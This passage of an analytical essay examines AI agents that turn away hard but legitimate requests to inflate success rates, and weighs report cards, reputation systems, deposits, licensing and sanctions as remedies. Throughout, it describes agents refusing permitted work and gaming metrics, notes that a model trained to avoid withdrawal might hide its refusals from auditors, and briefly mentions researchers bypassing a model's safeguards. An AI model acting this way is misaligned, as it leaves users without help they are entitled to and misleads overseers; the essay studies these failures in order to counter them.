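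This limit prevents large-scale avoidance but still allows some. Suppose a model would make errors in 8% of its summaries. If it refused 5% of the articles, all of them ones it would have gotten wrong, its error rate would fall to about 3.2%, slightly better than the 3.3% that led the relaunched leaderboard. No model can predict its errors that well, but if it would have gotten only half of the refused articles wrong, the rate would still fall to 5.8%.

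### What an AI report card should publish

Dranove and colleagues suggested that report cards should cover everyone with an illness rather than everyone who had an operation, because a surgeon could not then improve the figures by refusing to operate. California and Wisconsin already published death rates by illness, and the researchers found no robust evidence of selection there. This only weakly supports the idea, because they also thought those report cards had probably had little influence on doctors.

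For an AI agent, the equivalent is to report on everyone who asked for help. The card should show how many requests the service received, what share the agent accepted at each level of difficulty, and how many it solved out of all of them. Here is an invented card for a housing assistant:

| Difficulty | Requests received | Properly declined | Other refusals | Tried and failed | Solved | Solved, as a share of requests it should have taken |
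|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 60 | 40 | 790 | 7,110 | 90% |
| Hard | 2,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 450 | 450 | 24% |
| Not graded | 300 | 20 | 160 | 60 | 60 | 21% |

A conventional table would show that this assistant solved 85% of the cases it accepted. The card shows that, of the hard requests it should have taken, the assistant turned away more than half and solved only 24%. The last column penalizes both wrongful refusals and skimping, as does the ratio over all requests in the audit of agents A and B.

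Publishing refusals and failures separately lets readers decide how heavily to count each. A city choosing an assistant for eviction cases could count a failure as worse than a refusal, while a charity whose users have nowhere else to go might count them equally. The failures would also need to be broken down by severity, because a letter that gets no reply does less harm than advice that makes a tenant miss a deadline.

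As in the audit, independent reviewers should decide which refusals were proper, and ungraded requests should stay in the count. The card should also report how many requests the agent accepted but should have refused. Otherwise, an assistant could raise its acceptance rate by agreeing to improper requests, such as forging rent receipts. Any exemptions should depend on facts known when the request arrives, to avoid the difficulty New York had with patients in shock.

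Published success rates should compare agents within each level of difficulty. A charity that takes the disputes other services reject will have a low overall success rate, much as hospitals that treat the poorest and sickest patients can look worse than they are. Leivaditis and colleagues also warn that ranked tables exaggerate small differences. Broad bands based on margins of error would be fairer. With a million cases, though, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so agents should be placed in different bands only if the difference between them is also large enough to matter to users.

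Publication should be compulsory, because providers with good results are the most willing to publish them. *Hospital Characteristics and Early Enrollment Trends in the American College of Cardiology Voluntary Public Reporting Program* reports that 77% of the American hospitals that volunteered to publish their coronary intervention results had the top rating, compared with 44% of those that did not volunteer. If AI vendors could choose whether to publish, those whose agents turned away the most hard cases would have the least reason to publish.

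## Deciding whose reputation is at stake

A report card for an AI agent could name the instance, the model version, the deployer or the developer. A bad score deters avoidance only if it hurts whoever caused the avoidance.

### Four possible holders

A reputation restrains its holder best when the holder lasts, is hard to replace, controls which cases the agent takes, and loses something when users leave. None of the four possible holders meets all of these conditions.

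| Holder | How long it lasts | Cost of replacing it | Control over case selection | Loss when users leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Often one conversation | Almost nothing | Makes the refusal, but follows its training and instructions | None |
| Model version | Until the developer withdraws it | Low for a deployer that switches models, high for the developer | Its trained tendencies affect every copy | None of its own |
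| Deployer | Usually years | High for a known business, low for an anonymous seller | Writes the instructions and routing rules | Income, if the users were profitable |
| Developer | Usually years | Very high | Controls training, but not the deployer's rules | Sales, spread over many products |

Some agents keep memory files for months, so an instance's history can extend beyond one conversation, but their operators can copy or delete these files in seconds.

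A model version lasts longer but has no income or customers of its own. Its record can still help users predict how it will behave. A reputation can also give a provider a reason to behave well, but here that incentive applies to the companies behind the version, because only they have money to lose.

Of those companies, the deployer has the most direct control over which cases the agent takes. But a customer with a hard case often costs the deployer more than they bring in. If the owner of the cracked sofa gives up and shops elsewhere, the furniture shop may be better off. Reputation restrains the shop only if profitable customers hear about the sofa and care. A public benefits office lacks even that restraint, because its users can't go elsewhere.

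The developer has the most to lose overall, but may never see the shop's routing rules. Other firms may have contributed to the refusal too. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus the software that runs it and gives it tools. When agents from different organizations deal with each other, some failures are beyond any one organization's control, so they ask who can act on each risk. That test also makes sense for reputations, so the bad mark should go to whoever could have prevented the refusal.

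### What a version's record can predict

All copies of a model version share the same weights, so a record of 100,000 cases is a good guide to how the next copy will perform, while a surgeon's record is a much weaker guide to how a colleague will perform. But the version's record covers only how it ran at the time, with particular instructions and tools.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) defines an agent as a model, a stored state outside the model, and a protocol that sets the task and the prompt format. To claim that an agent still behaves the same after an upgrade, its operator has to run the old and new models with the same stored state and protocol. In one proposed test, the tester gets the agent to commit to a policy and then presses it to break that policy. A tenants' charity could adapt this by asking its assistant whether it accepts long disputes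 and then sending it one.

An agent's tools can change even when its model does not. *Experience Rot* (2026) studies agents that reuse what they learned from earlier tasks. As an example of conflicting tools, it cites the to-do list service Todoist, where priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and priority 4 is the highest in others. After an unannounced change of this kind, experienced agents failed on most tasks, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. An agent with a long record of success can therefore do worse than a new agent after a tool changes.

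The model can also change while everything around it stays the same. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reported that a supplier's update could make their whole system better or worse even when they had not changed any code.

A product can keep its name while the system behind it changes. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reconstructs the history of Zara, an agent that interviews job applicants for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March 26 and August 31, the firm put three sets of changes into service that could affect Zara's behavior, including new voice models and a large rewrite of the prompt. An applicant in August therefore met a somewhat different interviewer from the one an applicant met in March. The firm had requested models from its supplier by fixed version names, which kept new launches from changing Zara, but a supplier can still change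 the model it provides under the same version name.

A report card should therefore give the date of each result and the model, instructions and tools that produced it. When any of these change, the auditor can rerun a fixed sample to check whether the old record still predicts the new agent's behavior.

### The cost of cheap names

However, if every change started a new record, a company could shed a bad reputation just by changing something. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, where they asked how much cooperation is possible online when anyone can return under a new name.

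In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 each. If one cheats a cooperator, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps almost everyone honest: players cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. If players can change names at will, the rule fails because a cheat can return as a newcomer. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. That works in theory, but in a large population someone cheats by mistake in almost every round, so cooperation collapses.

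Making newcomers "pay their dues" does work. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them just often enough that nobody gains by starting again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other arrangement does significantly better. They argue that established players must expect higher payoffs than newcomers, or they would cheat and change names, and that the least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer benefits from newcomers to established players.

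The average payoff per round is then about

1 − α/(2 − α),

compared with 1 for full cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the loss is about 5%. If a fifth leave, it is 11%. Honest newcomers bear much of this cost because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

AI agents are replaced often, and a new version may well be better than the old one. Users who distrusted every new version would miss improvements, but an ordinary upgrade would erase a bad record if they trusted them all. Newcomers also have a reason to avoid hard cases, since a run of easy successes is the quickest way to build a record. A marketplace could use the period before a new agent is trusted to assign it a random sample of requests, including hard ones, and publish a score only afterwards.

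Entry fees are an alternative to dues, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter wealthy players can shut out poor ones. A vendor with millions of customers would hardly notice a $10,000 registration fee that would stop a small charity from offering its assistant. They also mention a bond, which a player forfeits if some authority finds misconduct. Honest players get their money back, but the scheme needs someone to judge misconduct.

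### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

In the model by Gatta and colleagues, an agent chooses each period between honest work and a single gain followed by a restart. The model also shows what a forfeitable deposit adds. It represents reputation by the average score, F, and the depth of the record behind it, M, both between 0 and 1. These determine v, the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent. In the numerical examples v = √(FM), so a perfect score attracts little business if it rests on a handful of reviews.

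Misconduct here means taking the clients' money, and it pays immediately

(θ − κS)v − κR,

where θ is the share of the entrusted business that the agent can take, κS is the deposit it forfeits, as a share of the same business, and κR is the cost of restarting. Honest work earns a fee f on each unit of business, minus the cost of good service and of tying up the deposit.

To compare the two courses, the agent also has to count future income, which the model discounts by a factor β per period. The comparison is simplest if reputations change so slowly that they are practically fixed. The agent then has no reason to spend on quality, and honest work is worth

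(f − aκS)v / (1 − β),

where a is the cost per period of tying up one unit of deposit. Misconduct is worth the immediate payoff plus the value of honest work after the restart, β(f − aκS)v₀ / (1 − β), where v₀ is the small volume of business that a newcomer attracts. (The full formula also allows for an agent that steals again after every restart, but that is less profitable with the numbers below.)

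Suppose θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, κR = 0.05, β = 0.9, a = 0.03 and v₀ = 0.01, all values Gatta and colleagues use. Two agents have perfect scores, but one has a thin record (M = 0.09, so v = 0.3) and the other a deep one (M = 0.81, so v = 0.9).

| | Thin record | Deep record |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work, no deposit | 0.180 | 0.540 |
| Misconduct, no deposit | 0.165 | 0.585 |
| Honest work, 10% deposit | 0.171 | 0.513 |
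| Misconduct, 10% deposit | 0.135 | 0.495 |

Without a deposit, the agent with the thin record stays honest and the one with the deep record steals. The agent with the deep record immediately gains 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 from misconduct. Restarting costs it 0.05, and later honest work adds only about 0.005, for a net gain of about 0.585. The break-even point is v = 0.45, so in this example clients are safe with the agent until they trust it with a lot of business.

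The model's least obvious result is that a better reputation can make an agent less trustworthy. A better reputation increases both the amount the agent can steal and the future fees it stands to lose. The agent can take 70 cents of each dollar at once, while at a 6% fee, all the future fees on that dollar of business are worth only 60 cents today, so the gain from stealing grows faster than the loss. At an 8% fee, the future fees would be worth 80 cents, and a better reputation would make the agent more trustworthy.

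A 10% deposit makes honesty the better choice for both agents. About 8% would be enough even for an agent with the best possible reputation. But deposits tie up money that honest agents could use elsewhere, and Gatta and colleagues show that a larger deposit never raises the effort an honest agent puts into its work and may lower it. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents misconduct.

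Treating reputations as fixed may overstate the harm of restarting, because it assumes the agent stays near the bottom forever. An agent would be more tempted to steal if it could rebuild its reputation in a few weeks or keep part of its old one. The full numerical solution confirms that forcing a complete restart generally leaves fewer situations in which misconduct benefits the agent.

### From stealing money to refusing hard cases

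The model describes an agent that runs off with its clients' funds. Refusing a hard case differs in ways that change the conclusions.

The provider saves a little on every hard case it turns away, and it may not be found out. A refusal often leaves the agent's reputation score unchanged or even improves it, whereas in the model misconduct always damages the agent's reputation. To account for this, ratings in the model would have to depend on the difficulty of the cases as well as the quality of service.

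A simple version of the comparison shows what matters most. Let g be the extra profit per period from refusing hard cases, and d the chance per period that someone exposes the practice. H is the value of continued honest work, V₀ is its value after a restart, and K is the cost of restarting plus any forfeited deposit. Refusing pays if

g > βd(H − V₀ + K).

If nobody can detect the refusals, d is zero and any gain is enough, however valuable the reputation.

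For the agent with the deep record, H = 0.540, V₀ = 0.006 and K = 0.05. Suppose refusing hard cases adds 10% to its fee income, or 0.0054 per period. Refusal is then no longer profitable once the chance of exposure exceeds about 1% per period. The 10% deposit lowers that threshold only to about 0.9%. The deposit that stopped the theft does little here because the agent already has far more to lose in future business than it gains from each period's refusals. The agent keeps refusing because it has no realistic prospect of getting caught. A marketplace with a limited budget should therefore spend it on auditing refusals before asking for larger deposits.

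The model also assumes that a single agent makes the choice, keeps the gain and bears the loss. With the housing assistant, the instance refuses, the charity or its vendor saves the money, and the tendency to refuse may come from the developer's training. The formula applies to the companies, provided they lose business when the assistant's refusals are exposed.

### What happened in open registries

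Since January 2026, a system called ERC-8004 has been meant to give AI agents portable identities and public reputations without a central operator. It runs on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or authorized operator can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13.

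| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

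An owner can easily evade the rule against rating one's own agent by opening a new wallet, putting a few cents in it and posting the review from there. To detect this, Xiong and colleagues traced which account first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers whose money came from a common source. This evidence is circumstantial, since strangers can get their first funds from the same place. But the largest groups also behaved like automated campaigns, giving one agent after another the same scores and labels.

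The scores would be easy to distort even without a campaign. The standard summary is a plain average, and the system accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. On Base, raising the typical agent's score past 90 cost about a quarter of a cent, while the typical agent had received 70 cents in payments. On each of the three blockchains, at most 1.3% of ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent.

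An owner can also transfer an agent's identity to someone else, so a buyer can acquire a good name without having earned it.

These figures come from young markets full of placeholders, so they are weak evidence about known companies' assistants. They do confirm Friedman and Resnick's worry that people can escape bad reputations when new identities are easy to get. Owners can also use such identities to manufacture good reputations.

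### Making ratings expensive to fake

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average rating with a median or similar measure, limiting how much any reviewer or group with a common funder can contribute, and requiring proof of a real transaction. They would also make influence costly, for example by having reviewers stake money that they lose if a dispute shows their rating was false.

Other designs use payments as evidence instead of reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the providers that a buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and looks at where else those customers spend money. Even a thousand fake customers count for little until they have spent real money at a provider the buyer already uses.

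They tested this on 66 million payments between agents and service providers, worth $6.1 million in total. The provider their best method ranked first was the one the buyer chose next for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when providers were ranked by number of customers. To push a fraudulent provider up the ranking, an attacker would have had to spend about 20% as much as the targeted buyers did, compared with 0.9% under a standard recommendation method. The team works at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used in most of these payments, so it has an interest in payment records becoming the basis of trust.

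*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the damage from fraud instead of trying to produce a reliable score. Each participant extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. If honest participants have extended $20 of trust to a group of frauds, the group can have at most $20 of honest buyers' money at risk at any time, even if it creates 10,000 new identities. A bad experience uses up the trust that connected the buyer to the seller.

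Payment records protect well against fake customers but poorly against cream-skimming. A tenant whom an agent turns away hasn't paid, so the people with the best reason to complain couldn't leave a rating if ratings required proof of payment. Anduin would not register them either. An agent that took only simple disputes would steadily attract paying customers and look excellent.

The remedy is for the service to give every user a signed receipt when a request arrives, before the agent decides whether to help. The receipt would entitle the user to leave one rating, whatever the agent decided. Fake requests would then be the main danger, so the marketplace would need to limit receipts per person or charge a small refundable deposit for each. The audit would still be necessary to check whether a refusal was justified, because users' ratings would not show that.

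### Tying the name to someone who can pay

A more direct way to deal with easily replaced names is to stop issuing them. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, of which each person can have only one in a given market. An intermediary checks who the applicant is, then certifies the new identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method that they compare to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other users learn that the holder can't get a second identifier, but not who the holder is. Support groups for people with stigmatized illnesses may need that privacy, but companies that sell AI agents seldom do, so an ordinary public register would be simpler for them.

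Such registers barely exist for AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh on this gap and two ways to fill it. The law could tie each agent to a legally responsible human, or make the agent a legal person with its own assets to pay judgments.

Arbel and colleagues try to combine these with an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would hold money and computing power in its own name, and an act would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, so every such act could be traced to a human owner. They also expect the agents in charge to guard the certificate, because an agent with different goals could use it to squander the company's resources. Over time, companies that failed to guard it would run out of money, and those that survived would behave like single actors with stable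 goals, which the law could influence through fines.

That last step is a prediction about long-run competition. It also wouldn't stop an A-corp from turning away hard cases, because refusals save money whether agents or people run the company. The proposal settles who would pay for misconduct, which is useful where agents trade without a known owner, but the furniture shop's vendor already has a company name and a bank account.

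A legal name doesn't show which model is running behind it. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, warn that an operator could build a good reputation with one model and then secretly replace it with another. They propose an identity with four parts: a digital fingerprint of the model, a profile of its behavior, cryptographic keys, and a record of the human who authorized it to act. If the behavior stops matching the fingerprinted model, users have a warning that someone has replaced the model.

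A deployer might switch models only to save money. If the cheaper model solves simple disputes equally well but declines twice as many long ones, a profile based on accuracy and speed could fail to show the difference. The profile should therefore include the agent's acceptance rate at each level of difficulty.

### When one name covers too much

The more a reputation attaches to a large company as a whole, the less people can learn from it about any one product. Suppose a developer's models handle 10 million requests a month for hundreds of deployers. One deployment, the tenants' assistant, receives 2,000 hard disputes and turns away 1,500. Those refusals lower the developer's overall acceptance rate by 0.015 percentage points. Nobody would notice, and a tenant who chose the assistant because of the developer's reputation would have learned nothing about how it handles long rent disputes.

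Large deployers have the same problem. A bank's reputation depends on its branches, app and interest rates, so an agent that brushes off complicated fraud claims may barely harm it.

Pooling gives a large company more reason than a small vendor to prevent a scandal in one product, because the scandal can hurt sales of all its others. Separate public records for each service keep this advantage if each record names the deployer and the developer. A summary for the whole company should show its worst services as well as its average, because the average alone would hide them.

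Separate records also help show who caused the refusals. If the tenants' assistant declines 75% of hard disputes while another charity's assistant, using the same model version, declines 5% of similar ones, the first charity's instructions, tools or routing rules are probably the cause. If every service using that version declines about 75%, the developer's training is the more likely cause. The comparison works only if the disputes are similarly difficult and deployers disclose which version they use.

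Another problem is what to do with a service's record when the service changes its model. Starting from zero would let a company easily escape a bad record by changing models, while keeping the old record unaltered would give it no credit for an improvement. One compromise is to count the old record as a fixed number of cases. Suppose the old assistant accepted 25% of hard requests, and its record counts as 200 cases. If the new one accepts 80%, the service's published rate would be 52.5% after the new assistant's first 200 hard requests and 75% after 2,000.

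This is fairer than the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, because it burdens companies with a bad history and not every newcomer. It works only if the record stays with the owner, so that a vendor can't escape it by founding a subsidiary. The same rule would make a company look too good if it replaced a good model with a worse one, so the card should also show the new assistant's own results from the first day, with a margin of error.

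## Licenses and the threat of losing them

Even when a company can't escape its record, it is up to customers to punish the company for it, and those with easy cases may not care how its agent treats people with hard ones. Licensing gives that job to an authority, which can screen providers before they start, set conditions on how they work, and stop them from working. Anyone designing a remedy for cream-skimming has to choose among these powers, and the history of the professions suggests that the power to stop providers from working has done little to prevent it.

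### How often professionals lose their licenses

The Medical Board of California issued 6,640 licenses to doctors in the year to June 2025 and recorded no outright denials, according to its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). Most of the screening had already happened through examinations and postgraduate training. The following year, the board received about 12,000 complaints, revoked 40 licenses and accepted 90 surrenders from doctors who faced charges or wanted to avoid them, according to its *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026). California has about 155,000 licensed doctors, so roughly one in 1,200 lost a license. The board put another 124 on probation, which usually lets a doctor keep working under conditions.

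A doctor's risk of discipline depends heavily on the state. Oshel and Steinbrook, in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, counted suspensions and restrictions as well as lost licenses. US boards averaged 0.81 such actions a year per 1,000 doctors, and Ohio's rate was almost 11 times that of neighboring Indiana. Oshel and Steinbrook attribute the gap to the boards, because they see no reason to think Ohio's doctors behave so much worse.

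Lawyers lose their licenses even less often. WTOP's *What Does It Take for an Attorney to Be Disbarred?* (2024) cites an American Bar Association estimate of fewer than 500 disbarments in 2021 among almost 1.4 million lawyers, or at most about one in 2,800. The Illinois State Bar Association's *ARDC Releases 2024 Annual Report* reports 17 disbarments among the state's 96,821 lawyers, although the regulator received 4,706 requests for investigation that year.

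Refusing clients is not one of the published grounds for removal. Of the 126 revocations and surrenders that the Medical Board of California classified in 2024–25, 44 involved gross negligence or incompetence, 24 illness or addiction, 15 improper prescribing, 10 sexual misconduct, 7 fraud, 5 criminal convictions and 1 unlicensed activity. The other 20 fell under "unprofessional conduct", a broad category that could include a case of refusing patients.

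Illinois ARDC, the state's regulator of lawyers, reports that 70% of formal complaints against lawyers in 2024 alleged fraud or deception. The most common grievance behind investigations, at 25%, was neglect of a case, which resembles skimping, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Highlights from the Illinois Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission’s 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Clients and former clients, a group that excludes people whom a lawyer turned away at the first phone call, started 52% of the investigations.

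### Was revocation ever the main deterrent?

The threat of losing a license probably does not prevent cream-skimming, because most cream-skimming breaks no rule. A surgeon may usually decline a patient who is not an emergency, and a contingency-fee lawyer may turn down a sound claim because it is small. Even where there is a duty to serve, regulators have relied on fines and reprimands more than on taking away licenses.

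After the report cards appeared, most of the heart surgeons surveyed admitted to avoiding hard cases. Since avoidance was so common, the fact that regulators rarely take away licenses is not convincing evidence that the threat of losing one works.

The threat of losing a license may even encourage avoidance. A doctor can be negligent only toward patients they have accepted, and risky work leads to more reports to the regulator. In 2024–25, the Medical Board of California received 14 reports of malpractice settlements in neurosurgery, which has 761 certified specialists in the state, and 7 in pediatrics, which has 13,581. These figures compare specialties, not patients, but a surgeon who worries about such reports has a reason to decline the frailest patients. In the decision rule, the threat of discipline for bad results raises L, the loss from failure, but doesn't change the payoff from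 declining.

Removing licenses seems useful for enforcing milder sanctions, such as probation. In the second quarter of 2026, six earlier petitions by the Medical Board of California to revoke a doctor's probation ended in four license revocations, one license surrender and one further term of probation. That quarter, 27 doctors completed their probation.

### The deterrence condition

For a threat to deter a company that cares only about its own payoff, the chance of detection times the sanction must exceed the gain from misconduct:

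qS > G.

Agent B in the audit example declined 150 hard requests in a month. If each refusal saves 2.4, as in the first worked example, then G = 150 × 2.4 = 360. With a 10% chance of detection, the sanction must exceed 360/0.1 = 3,600.

If the company earns 7.8 on each of 800 easy requests a month, or about 208 a day, a sanction of 3,600 is about 17 days' profit. The table shows how the necessary sanction changes with the chance of detection and the time between audits.

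| Chance of detection | Refusals before an audit | Sanction must exceed | Days of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 (one month) | 3,600 | 17 |
| 10% | 1,800 (one year) | 43,200 | 208 |
| 90% | 150 (one month) | 400 | 2 |
| 90% | 1,800 (one year) | 4,800 | 23 |

A regulator that audits the logs every month and usually finds the refusals can deter them by taking two days' profit. If it audited only once a year and usually missed them, it would have to take seven months' profit.

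Delay also weakens the threat. California cases that went through both the board and the state's lawyers took an average of 3.1 years. At that pace, a developer might well retire a model version before the regulator ruled on it.

The threat of losing a license works only if the party that gains from the refusals also bears the loss. For the housing assistant, that party is the charity or its vendor, not the AI instance. The threat would influence the agent itself only if training had made it weigh such losses when deciding whether to help.

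There is little sign that models try to avoid being withdrawn by default. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of refusals, removing the threat that a model would be replaced did not change how often models refused, although the study did not threaten to replace them for refusing. A developer could try to train a model to avoid being withdrawn, but the model would then also have a reason to hide its refusals from auditors. Sanctioning the company instead avoids that risk.

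### What authorities have penalized in AI systems

Regulators have already restricted or withdrawn AI systems, but the best-known cases concerned dangerous behavior and not cream-skimming.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered a construction closure on November 5, and another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic the next day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the DMV wants evidence that the cars can respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

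Waymo's case is a useful model of a limited sanction, even though its cars had attempted something they should have left alone, which is the opposite of turning away hard work. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), rules the DMV adopted in April let it restrict part of a driverless service. Waymo could therefore keep operating on city streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week.

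The US government took much broader action against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for general use. On June 12, 2026, three days after their release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what it considered a narrow problem.

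The problem was that researchers at Amazon had found a possible route to misuse by bypassing Fable's safeguards and getting it to find software vulnerabilities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. The law firm considers the legal theory new because the Commerce Department had previously said that remote access to software was not an export.

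The government let selected American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

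The authorities in both cases penalized an AI system for doing too much, and no comparable penalty exists for refusing legitimate work. A developer that can be penalized only when its models do too much has a reason to make them refuse more hard cases. A license condition on wrongful refusals would counter this, as long as the regulator continued to penalize dangerous help.

Other authorities have focused mainly on whom to admit and on what conditions. England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorized Garfield.Law in 2025 as a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. Clients approve each step, the system does not suggest case law, and named solicitors remain responsible. In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews some existing prescriptions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

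These arrangements guard against bad legal work and bad prescriptions, but they also exclude some difficult work from the start, such as writing a first prescription. An auditor should not count such an exclusion as cream-skimming if the regulator required it for safety. But a company that helps write the conditions of its license could propose safety limits that exclude its least profitable cases, so the regulator should ask for evidence that those cases are dangerous before it agrees.

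### Withdrawing a version that millions use

When California revokes a doctor's license, the doctor's patients can go to other doctors, but withdrawing a model version stops all of its copies. This is an advantage if the avoidance comes from the model's weights, because a single order removes it everywhere. Waymo's earlier recall similarly covered all 3,871 vehicles in its fleet, after seven of them drove into closed freeway lanes in May.

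Suspending an agent's license can easily harm users more than its refusals did. In the audit example, agent B solved 745 problems in a month and would have solved about 75 more if it had accepted every hard request. Shutting it down for a month would deprive users of 745 solutions, and B would have to accept every hard case for ten months to make up for the loss. If another agent could immediately solve 90% of the problems B would have solved, the loss would fall to about 75, and B could make up for it in one month.

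The June withdrawal shows that substitutes protect some users better than others. People who opened a new session in one of Anthropic's own products got their default model or the older Opus 4.8, according to 9to5Mac. Businesses that sent requests to Fable 5 through Anthropic's developer platform got errors until they switched models.

The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes a company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. The company told a court that the order had done "existential" harm to its business. Because it is suing, it has a reason to stress its losses, but a tenants' charity that had built its assistant around one model could suffer similar harm. The order also cut off the UK AI Security Institute while it was testing the models.

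Such costs make the threat of withdrawal less credible. The US government imposed controls on a widely used model when it saw a risk to national security, but lifted them within three weeks. It would probably hesitate much longer before acting against an agent that turned away difficult rent disputes. Companies would expect this hesitation, just as hospitals have little reason to expect Medicare to cut them off.

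A smaller sanction can therefore deter more than a larger one that the regulator rarely imposes. The company in the earlier example gains 360 from a month of refusals and faces a 10% chance of detection. A shutdown would cost it 60,000, but if the regulator would order one in only one detected case in 20, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.05 × 60,000 = 300, and the company still profits from refusing. A fine of 4,000 that the regulator always imposes has an expected cost of 0.1 × 4,000 = 400, which is enough to deter it.

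### Replacement by a near-copy

A developer can escape a withdrawal order as easily as a bad reputation by changing the system's name. If the order applied only to the old name, the developer could train the withdrawn version a little further and offer it to the same customers under a new one, and the refusals would continue.

The two US cases differed on this. The Commerce Department's order named two models, and Anthropic's other models remained available. Anthropic later tested several of those, along with rivals' models, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable had in Amazon's report. If that is right, the order removed little of the ability that prompted it, although the government may have been more worried about what else a bypass could unlock.

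California's restriction applies to Waymo's permits, so the company can't avoid it by renaming its software. But a new version can still fail in the same way. Waymo updated its software after the May incidents and resumed freeway rides in July, and by November its cars were again entering construction zones.

An order against an agent that avoids hard cases should therefore cover the company's service, whichever model runs it, and should end only when the service passes a test. The auditor could rerun the requests that the old version declined and add 200 new hard ones, because the developer might have trained the replacement on the old ones. If the pass mark is 80% acceptance of the new requests, a version that would accept only 60% of such requests in the long run would have almost no chance of passing. The auditor should also check the results, in case the agent accepts hard requests but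 skimps on the work.

### Sanctions short of withdrawal

Medical boards have several options between doing nothing and revoking a license. FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* lists reprimands, probation, limits on practice such as the loss of prescribing rights, and suspension. Most of these have a counterpart for AI services, but some need changes to be effective against cream-skimming.

Fines are the simplest penalty. In the earlier pricing example, a vendor that charges 99 cents per resolution loses about 80 cents on each complicated damage claim it attempts. Declining 150,000 of them saves it about $120,000, so with a 10% chance of detection, the fine must exceed about $1.2 million to deter this. The threshold is the same for large and small companies because the fine only has to outweigh the gain, not threaten the company's survival.

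Fines of this size are already under discussion, though not for refusing customers. A draft bill in Congress would let the government fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day for knowingly making false statements about how they manage risk, according to the Cato Institute.

Supervised operation would require a person to approve each refusal before the agent sends it. If a review costs the vendor $5 and a refusal saves it 80 cents, needless refusals stop being profitable even if nobody audits them later. The reviewer must work for someone other than the vendor, and the regulator should refund the fee when a refusal was proper. Without the refund, the vendor would save money by letting the agent help with forged receipts. Urgent requests would need a fast reviewer, since a tenant with a hearing tomorrow can't wait three days.

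Supervision may work better for AI agents than for doctors. Oshel and Steinbrook don't count probation as a serious sanction because medical boards can't enforce most of its conditions, such as a rule that a chaperone must attend certain examinations. A deployer's software can hold back every refusal until a reviewer approves it, and an auditor can check the log, though this would not catch an agent that accepts a hard case and skimps on the work.

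Limits on use need the most care. Authorities usually restrict the work that a provider does badly or that poses the most danger. Waymo lost access to freeways, and OpenAI, after a government request reported by DW, agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. If a housing assistant avoids long disputes, a regulator applying the same logic would bar it from handling them, which would give the deployer what it wanted.

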